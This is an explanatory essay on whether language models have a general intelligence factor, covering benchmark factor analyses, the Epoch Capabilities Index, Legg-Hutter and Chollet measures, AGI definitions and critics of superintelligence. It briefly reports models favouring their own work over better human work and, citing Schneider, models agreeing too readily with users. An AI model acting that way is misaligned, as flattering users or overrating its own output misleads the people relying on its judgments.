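Researchers and companies measure language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The methods psychologists use to analyze people's test scores also work on benchmark scores, with models in place of people. Most of these analyses find a large general factor, usually larger than the one in people. But models differ in size, training and release date, and these differences could produce a general factor in ways that have no close counterpart in people.

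### Factor studies of language models

In an early analysis published in 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. A year later, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample and found one dominant factor, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. They preferred the term "achievement" for what the tests measured, because it resembled crystallised knowledge and they saw little sign of fluid reasoning. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, notes that this factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. That correlation is stronger than the one between brain size and intelligence in adults, but it leaves almost two-thirds of the variance unexplained.

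Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor largely reflects model size. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when he subtracted from each score what the model's size would predict. He then built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. It fitted better than an ordinary factor model, and the dominant factor disappeared. But size may give an AI model a real general ability, in which case subtracting the effect of size also removes that ability from the scores. Even after the subtraction, the tests correlated about as strongly as many tests of people do.

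*AI Cartography*, by Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), compared six possible structures for the test results of more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. It adopted one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each of six benchmarks. This structure was tested on pairs of questions left out of the fitting, one that a model got right and one that it got wrong. It assigned a higher chance of success to the question the model got right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a general factor alone and 50 per cent for guessing. Six unrelated factors also reached 95 per cent, but they fitted the overall pattern of correlations worst. One number per model therefore predicts a great deal, and adding a number for each benchmark improves the predictions a little.

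Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed scores from Artificial Analysis, which runs models through a common set of tests. They too found a single factor, on which every benchmark loaded above 0.76, and concluded that many current benchmarks measure the same thing.

| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
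| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | General factor with about 66% of the variance |
| Kearns | Open LLM Leaderboard | Reasoning subtasks | Factor analysis, then a correction for size | First factor with 72% of the shared variance before the correction |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 | Comparison of six structures | General factor plus one factor per benchmark |
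| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% of the variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | First component with 90% of the variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Components, factors and prediction | First component with 79.4% of the variance |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because some are shares of the total variance and others are shares of the variance the tests have in common.

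### Krakauer's falling first component

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately. He used four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
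| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before they answer. Krakauer argues that developers at first all improved their models the same way, by making them larger and training them on more text, so every ability rose together. Later the developers specialised, and the abilities no longer rose together.

Four models are far too few to support the last figure, 64 per cent. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, chance would still give the first component at least half of the variance on average. That figure is therefore close to what one would see with no general factor, but it is also compatible with a strong one. Krakauer acknowledges that he could not apply his significance test to this period.

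He has somewhat better evidence from the two middle periods, with seven models in each. When a fifth benchmark of graduate-level science questions was included, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92 per cent in the earlier period to 77 per cent in the later one. Each period was short, so models' general improvement over time can't explain much of the difference. But seven models is still a small sample, and a second component did not exceed what chance would produce in any period or battery that he could test.

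Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores, after which seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative. Most of this follows from the arithmetic of the subtraction, though Krakauer took it as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so what remains of each score is roughly its difference from that model's average. A model's five differences must add up to zero, which forces the correlations between benchmarks to average about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), which suggests two smaller group factors like those in human tests.

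### Zhu's two tests

Zhu took a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026, which had complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations. Each configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons. Eight benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions. Zhu called the other four "economic" because they imitate paid work, such as carrying out a bank's procedures for a customer. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79.

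Release date accounted for about half of the variance in the general factor. Zhu therefore subtracted the part of each score that release date predicted and repeated the analysis with three factors. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This fall of about 15 points is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When the analysis included only one configuration per model, the share fell by 24 points.

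Zhu tested whether the economic benchmarks measure a separate ability. Zhu first applied a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing the number of factors, and under this rule one factor was enough for all 12 benchmarks. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the economic benchmarks grouped on one of them, with academic knowledge and hard physics problems on the other two. But the three factors were strongly correlated.

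The second test was about prediction:

1. Zhu set aside one economic benchmark and summarised each model's results on the other 11, either as a single average or as scores on three factors.
2. A statistical method learned from four-fifths of the models how these summaries relate to the missing benchmark.
3. It then predicted the missing scores of the remaining fifth, and Zhu repeated the procedure until every model had a prediction.

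The single average explained 77 per cent of the variance in the economic benchmarks. The three factors explained 81 per cent, which reduced the squared error by about a sixth. They also helped with seven of the eight other benchmarks, so what the average leaves out is not specific to paid work.

One factor is therefore enough by the first test but too few by the second. Both results can hold because the first test, the counting rule, is much harder for a second component to pass. The rule keeps a second component only if its eigenvalue exceeds 95 per cent of those that random tables of the same size produce, which here meant exceeding 1.57. The 12 eigenvalues must add up to 12, and the first was 9.53, leaving 2.47 for the other 11. The second component would have needed 64 per cent of that remainder to pass. It had 0.91, or 37 per cent, which is about four times an equal share. A component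 of this size can fail the rule and still improve predictions. Similarly, overall size accounts for most of the differences in people's body measurements, but people of the same overall size still have arms of different lengths.

The advantage of using several factors depends on the prediction method. Zhu found it with linear methods, which add up weighted scores. Two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by thresholds, did much worse with three factors than with the average. The small sample probably explains this reversal, because trees often need more than 96 cases to make good use of extra information, and these two were already less accurate than the linear methods when given only the average. But Zhu's plan did not specify a method, which weakens the result.

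The 11 remaining benchmarks also sometimes included a close relative of the missing one. Two of the 12 come from Terminal-Bench, which has models perform tasks by typing commands, and two come from τ-Bench. Several factors may predict one Terminal-Bench score better than one factor does partly because the other Terminal-Bench score is still in the data. Zhu acknowledges that setting aside all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test.

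### Other causes of a general factor

Later models are better at almost everything, and this alone can produce a large first component. If benchmarks had nothing in common except that scores rise with release date, the correlation between any two would be the product of their correlations with the date. In Krakauer's data, the date accounts for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in each of five benchmarks, so on that assumption the first component would account for 58 to 78 per cent of the total variance. It actually accounted for 90 per cent, and for 77 per cent after he removed the trend. Time can therefore explain much of the general factor, but scores on different benchmarks also correlate among models of the same age.

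Whether to remove the trend depends on the question. A customer choosing between two models released in the same month should ignore it. The trend is part of the answer for someone who wants to know whether abilities rise together as AI improves. But it doesn't show that a single capacity is responsible. Developers work on every ability their customers will pay for, so mathematics and programming could both improve each year through separate efforts.

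Shared training data is harder to rule out. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and a model that learns more of this text will probably improve at law, history and chemistry together. This resembles Thomson's sampling model, with the facts and procedures in the text as the small abilities. Developers also know the popular benchmarks and can train for them, and test questions sometimes leak into the training data. None of these studies can separate the effects of shared text from those of a shared capacity, because that would require a large group of capable models trained on different material.

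The result also depends on which benchmarks are included, and a wider selection might weaken the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues kept only benchmarks with scores for more than 100 models, which favours the popular ones. Zhu left the only benchmark with images out of the main analysis because too few models had taken it. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, a standard test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. The scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks. Six of the models also had scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract puzzles, and for these the two tests correlated at 0.87. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that visual reasoning may be partly separate from what most benchmarks measure.

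Many leaderboard entries are also modified copies of a few base models, as Hardy and colleagues point out, so a sample of thousands contains far fewer independent cases. They found that who submitted a model accounted for about 9 per cent of the variance in scores, more than its architecture did. Near-copies do not seem to have inflated Zhu's general factor, since its share of the common variance rose to 90 per cent when the analysis included only one configuration per model.

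Finally, the number of factors depends on the rule for counting them. Two common rules gave one factor for Zhu's data and a third gave four. Aviya Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. Their method included a rule that keeps any component with more variance than a single test, which with 44 benchmarks is only 2.3 per cent of the total. The difference between Burnell's three factors and Haznitrama's one therefore need not reflect any difference between the models they studied.

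### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks on a single scale so that people can compare models over time. A simple average would not work, because old models never took the newest benchmarks and developers seldom run new models on the oldest. Anson Ho and colleagues described a solution in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using 38 benchmarks and 179 models. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The expected score, as a fraction of the maximum, is

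1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model should score 50 per cent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. A computer searches for the combination of capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fits all the known scores.

For example, suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a new one has a difficulty of 160, and both have a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 145 should score about 82 per cent on the first and 18 per cent on the second. Results from models tested on both benchmarks show how far apart the two difficulties are, so older models tested only on the first can be compared with newer models tested only on the second.

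The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any expected score, so a model at 174 is not 5 per cent more intelligent than a model at 166. The calculation also assumes that one number per model is enough. If a model is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at programming, the index will place it in between.

The index is still useful for following the field as a whole. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Small differences mean less because the scores are uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, runs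 from 145.3 to 148.5.

### Uneven profiles and real work

Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, and models can rank differently on them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. If these small gaps are real, neither model is better at both, and their ranking depends on how much someone values programming.

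Benchmarks may also miss abilities that matter at work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that most benchmarks contain only tasks that are easy to grade, that developers sometimes train for them, and that their makers often design them to separate new models from old ones, with no comparison to people. Hong and colleagues instead gave models tasks from their own organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. The first round had six models and 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65 per cent.

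Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared newer versions of both models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models in this round met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and have trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

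The 17-point gap is good evidence that models with the same index score can differ in practice, but its exact size means little. If the November round also had 11 equally weighted tasks, the gap could come from just two tasks that one model completed fully and the other failed completely. Another employer's work might also favour the model that scored lower here. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall while calling it bad at software engineering. The researchers chose fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate, which amounts to giving those fields no weight.

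AI ability profiles look even more uneven when compared with those of people. AI has surpassed people on a growing list of benchmarks, but it still fails at most freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which covers work such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Judges compare each result with the work of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 per cent. When the test first appeared, the best model did so on 2.5 per cent.

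### What a large first factor implies

Correlations as high as Zhu's make a rough ranking of models possible. If 12 benchmarks all correlated at 0.79 and scores followed the usual bell curve, one of two randomly chosen models would beat the other on all 12 about 42 per cent of the time. With correlations of 0.5, which are closer to those between people's test scores, the figure would be 15 per cent. How the benchmarks are weighted matters most when comparing models released around the same time, because the correlations are lower after controlling for release date.

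The size of the first factor doesn't measure how capable the models are, since adding 20 points to every score would leave every correlation unchanged. In Krakauer's data, the first component was largest in 2023 and early 2024, when models were much weaker than they are now. He argues that as models progress towards general intelligence, a single component should account for more and more of the variation in their scores. By that standard, a group of models could surpass people at everything and still be moving away from general intelligence, if each model's margin differed from field to field. His result concerns how models differ from one another, so it gives no reason to doubt that one of them could surpass people at everything.

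A general factor among models also cannot place people on the same scale, since it misses any ability that all the models have or all of them lack, just as the general factor in people misses the ability to use language. Haznitrama and colleagues tested both models and people, and their results show how much a general factor can hide. In small trials, people solved about 44 per cent of pattern puzzles written as text, while an earlier study found that people solved 81 per cent of the picture version. Models generally did better with text. In a game of searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only images and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description of the same scene. People did about equally well either way. Newer models may have overcome this weakness, but even ten versions of a text-only benchmark would not have revealed it. To find out whether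 a machine dominates people, researchers have to give both the same tasks and compare them on each one.

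## Measures of intelligence that cover every task

IQ tests and benchmarks use a chosen set of tasks, and the same minds might rank differently on another set. A measure that counted every possible task would avoid the need to select some. Researchers have proposed one such measure and several less ambitious alternatives, but all of them still require deciding how much each task counts.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

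The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter surveyed about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, which defines intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turns this definition into a formula. An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. The rewards in any one environment add up to at most 1. A chess environment, for example, might give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

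The measure covers every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, and define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the environments μ, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. A string of a trillion zeros has a low *K* because a short program can print it, while a typical random string of the same length needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

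Giving simple environments more weight is meant to reward Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, and an agent that prefers simple explanations will do well in the simple environments, which have the most weight.

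Legg and Hutter show that the measure puts some simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores poorly. One that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards scores higher, and also outscores IBM's Deep Blue, which can only play chess. Agents that remember more or plan further ahead score higher still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every program consistent with its experience and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, scores highest. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank, but suggest they might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

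No computer can run AIXI or calculate *K* exactly, so the formula defines intelligence but can't be used directly to test it. Legg and Hutter proposed approximating it by generating random environments, testing agents in them and replacing *K* with a measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness attempted an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

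### The choice of reference machine

The value of *K* depends on which computer runs the programs. Legg and Hutter call this computer the reference machine. It can be any universal machine, meaning one that can run any other computer's programs, given a suitable translator. But the same task may need a short program on one machine and a longer one on another. A card game, for example, takes less code to describe in a programming language with a built-in command for shuffling.

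Suppose agent A earns a reward of 1 in the first of two environments, agent B earns 1 in the second, and each earns nothing anywhere else.

| | *K* of first environment | *K* of second environment | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reference machine | 3 | 5 | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| Second reference machine | 5 | 3 | 1/32 | 1/8 |

A is four times as intelligent as B on the first machine but only a quarter as intelligent as B on the second, although neither agent has changed.

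Switching machines can lengthen a shortest program by at most the length of the translator. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter when *K* is in the trillions, but they matter much more here because each bit doubles or halves a weight. Two bits were enough to reverse the order of A and B, and 100 bits could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the dependence can be extreme. One of their proofs works as follows:

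1. Take a version of AIXI built for an ordinary reference machine and note its first action.
2. Define an environment in which that action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever.
3. Choose a new set of weights that gives this environment 99 per cent of the total.

AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some choice of machine puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

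The choice of machine matters much less for prediction than for choosing actions. A predictor sees what happens next whether or not its guess was right, so it makes only a limited number of errors before its experience outweighs a bad starting assumption. But an agent that starts out convinced that an action leads to disaster will never try it, and so may never discover its mistake.

Defenders of the measure reply that such machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged that rankings can change with the machine, but they expected switching between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to answer this by imagining machines that simulate one another at random, with shorter translation programs being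 more likely. He looked for a stable long-run probability for each machine and found that none exists.

Another suggestion is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This rule might not exclude the troublesome machines either. Leike and Hutter describe one that makes AIXI follow a given policy unless the policy's expected reward is close to zero. If the threshold is 1 per cent of the maximum reward, the machine can run ordinary programs with at most 7 extra bits. The translator in the other direction is also fairly short if the policy is simple, such as doing nothing.

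The appeal to natural machines is plausible for comparing agents as different as AIXI and one that acts at random. It helps less with pairs like A and B, where each agent is better at something, and these are the pairs a universal measure was supposed to rank.

Leike and Hutter also proved that if every computable environment counts, no agent dominates any other. Whenever two agents would act differently, someone can write an environment that rewards one choice forever and never rewards the other, so each agent is better somewhere. A superintelligence therefore couldn't be at least as good as people in every computable environment. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem by referring to "domains of interest", a phrase that excludes environments that exist only to punish a particular agent.

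Even with an agreed reference machine, complex environments count for very little. An environment with a *K* of 100 has a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments are more complex than this, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. An agent could be far better than people at designing drugs, and that skill would add almost nothing to its score.

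### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to rule out a generally superior mind. It implies that every method of learning or optimisation has the same average performance if all possible problems count equally, so no method is best for every problem.

Suppose a program sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. After any two opening digits, the third is 0 in one string and 1 in another, so every prediction rule is right for exactly four of the eight possible strings. If all eight are equally likely, predicting that the third digit will match the second is no better than predicting that it will differ. But if 000 and 111 each turn up 30 per cent of the time, and the other six strings share the remaining 40 per cent equally, the first rule is right 73 per cent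 of the time and the second 27 per cent.

The theorem therefore depends on equal weights, which Legg and Hutter point out their measure doesn't use. With equal weights, people would also predict no better than chance, since most possible problems have no pattern. The theorem is no reason to think that machines can't surpass people at problems that do have patterns.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) still cite the theorem against definitions of intelligence that cover everything computable. They also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it divided that energy among infinitely many. This is a better argument, because resources are always limited, but it assumes that work on one task contributes nothing to the others. They note themselves that learning several tasks together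 can help when the tasks share a structure, though it can hurt when the tasks compete.

If a ranking needs unequal weights, researchers could state which tasks they care about. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring average performance over a stated distribution of tasks, without assuming that intelligence explains it. Of two models with the same average, one may fail at easy tasks and the other at hard ones, so the paper adds a second figure, generality, for how tightly a model's successes cluster at one end of the difficulty scale. A high value doesn't mean that the model is capable. By the paper's formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder is an eighth as general as one that stops at difficulty 1.

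### Chollet's measure

Legg and Hutter's measure counts only an agent's results, not how it achieves them, so an impossibly large table of stored answers would get full credit. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how different the new tasks are from the old. If two systems reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after 10 hours of practice and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition, provided it didn't start with more relevant knowledge.

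Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this ability. The first two versions consist of visual puzzles that the system has not seen before. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the system in interactive environments without giving it the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, regards efficiency as part of intelligence, so its *Leaderboard* shows cost per task alongside the scores.

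Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to the maximum within the year.

| System | Set-up | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | ARC Prize's evaluation | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | ARC Prize's evaluation | 0.43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| Tufa Labs | Winning entry in the 2026 contest | 72.56% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's adapter | 100% |

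The first two scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model keep notes, and the run that scored 62.7 per cent cost 26,000 dollars, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 99.9 per cent score with OpenAI's software comes from Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 per cent. The best ARC-AGI-2 score in the contest results of 4 December was 91.25 per cent, up from 24.03 per cent the year before, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

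The 37-point gap between the two GPT-6 Astra results shows how much the score depends on what counts as the system. If the harness is part of the system, the higher score is fair, but Chollet's measure must then treat any useful knowledge in the harness as prior knowledge. Once a model scores 100 per cent, the test also can't measure how much better a later model is.

Chollet's measure still needs weights for different tasks, since one system may learn games faster and another may learn languages faster. Learning quickly on ARC-AGI may also be a poor guide to performance on other work. Dhar and colleagues found that the models with higher scores on its first two versions were not necessarily the ones people preferred on LMArena, a site where users compare models' answers.

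### A definition with ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) limits its measure to human abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It divides these into ten abilities based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which includes the hierarchy that John Carroll built from human test scores. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

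| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on the project's website, so the score of 57 doesn't apply to models from late 2026. Google DeepMind has since introduced its own cognitive framework, and *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest to build tests for the framework.

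GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability and better on seven, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. But how far it falls short of 100 per cent depends heavily on them. Its score would be 97 per cent (29 of 30 points) if only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, but 23 per cent (7 of 30) if only memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did.

Critics object to both the weights and the addition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider such weights arbitrary. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that cannot retain new information could be generally intelligent, however many points it earned elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises using an ordinary average, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root instead would give both models a score of 0, because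 neither has any points for memory storage.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They say that other weights could be reasonable, that a system with a total score of 90 and no memory storage would in effect have amnesia, and that researchers should report the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the fixed list still has an advantage. Because psychologists chose the abilities beforehand, a developer can't claim success by picking the ones its system happens to be good at. But the scale stops at the level of a highly proficient person, so it can't measure how far a machine exceeds people.

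### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that people only think of themselves as general. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory and speed to search through enough moves.

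Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he said a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models come close to this. He also found it remarkable that people invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

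Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, deny that they confused the two ideas. They say that people have neither kind of intelligence, because with limited time, memory and attention a person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A small example supports this claim. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so the number of rules for sorting those sets into two groups is 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to state one is to list which group each set belongs to. No person or machine could learn more than a minute fraction of them.

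Counting all possible problems makes every mind look narrow, whereas Hassabis's criterion makes very different minds look equally general because it ignores limits on resources. Even a cheap computer can calculate anything computable if it has enough time and memory, so the criterion doesn't distinguish that computer from a genius. Neither approach helps to compare people with a machine that has limited resources and works on problems people care about.

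Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues argue that the world's best chess player, Magnus Carlsen, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better. This suggests that the best human performance is a poor guide to how well a task can be done, which makes superhuman performance in other fields more plausible.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has this intelligence if it can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and also adapt to useful tasks people can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills. This is close to Chollet's measure, but they reject his use of human performance as a benchmark and object to calling such a system general.

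Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to do best. They doubt, for example, that a system that also had to fold laundry would predict the shapes of proteins as well as AlphaFold, which made large gains because its developers concentrated on that one task. They add that a broad system might avoid this disadvantage by containing specialised parts.

A system could meet this definition without being a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense at any given moment, because it might have to learn each skill when needed and perhaps lose another. Although it would specialise in what it learns, the same system would still have to be able to learn every human task, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by general intelligence.

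The definition also doesn't specify which tasks outside the human range are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues mention economic value and social agreement as possible standards, but say their argument doesn't depend on the choice of standard. Any ranking of systems would depend on it, however.

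## What the objection to a single scale implies for superintelligence

Every overall measure of intelligence proposed so far requires someone to decide how much each task counts. Critics of the idea of superintelligence start from this problem and reach conclusions of very different strength:

- No single number measures intelligence.
- No mind is more intelligent than another.
- No machine will ever far exceed people across the board.

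Someone could accept that no single number measures intelligence and still expect a machine to outperform people at everything. Predicting that no machine will do so requires evidence about machines as well as an argument about measurement.

### The critics' case

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He points out that every living species has an unbroken line of ancestors going back some three billion years, so bacteria and cockroaches are as highly evolved as people. If intelligence were a single dimension, someone should be able to rank animals as different as a gorilla, an octopus and a parrot, but nobody has evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly likewise expects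 hundreds of "extra-human" kinds of machine mind, each surpassing people in some respects but none in all. In *Without a theory of intelligence* (August 2026), he still held that nobody knows what intelligence is or how it works, in people or in machines.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more carefully that any choice of weights is arbitrary. Suppose researchers list every type of task, decide how important each one is and combine the results in a formula, perhaps one that heavily penalises failure at important tasks. The formula might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, but another formula that is about as plausible will always give a very different figure. Choosing the formula that suits people would be arbitrary too. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost all their plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

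Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. An image classifier that is usually accurate may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that they lack general intelligence. Yet on a single scale, the classifier's mistake would put it far below people.

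The philosopher Susan Schneider describes a similar mixture in language models. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), she calls them "savant systems" because they can write a ten-page paper in seconds but also invent facts and agree too readily with their users. She rejects the common assumption that AI must match people in every ability before it can surpass them. To match a person exactly, a language model would have to become worse at some things, and no developer would have a reason to make it worse. She suggests that AI may never surpass people in every respect, and might remain poor at reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality. But she thinks a savant system could become a superintelligence without ever having been humanlike.

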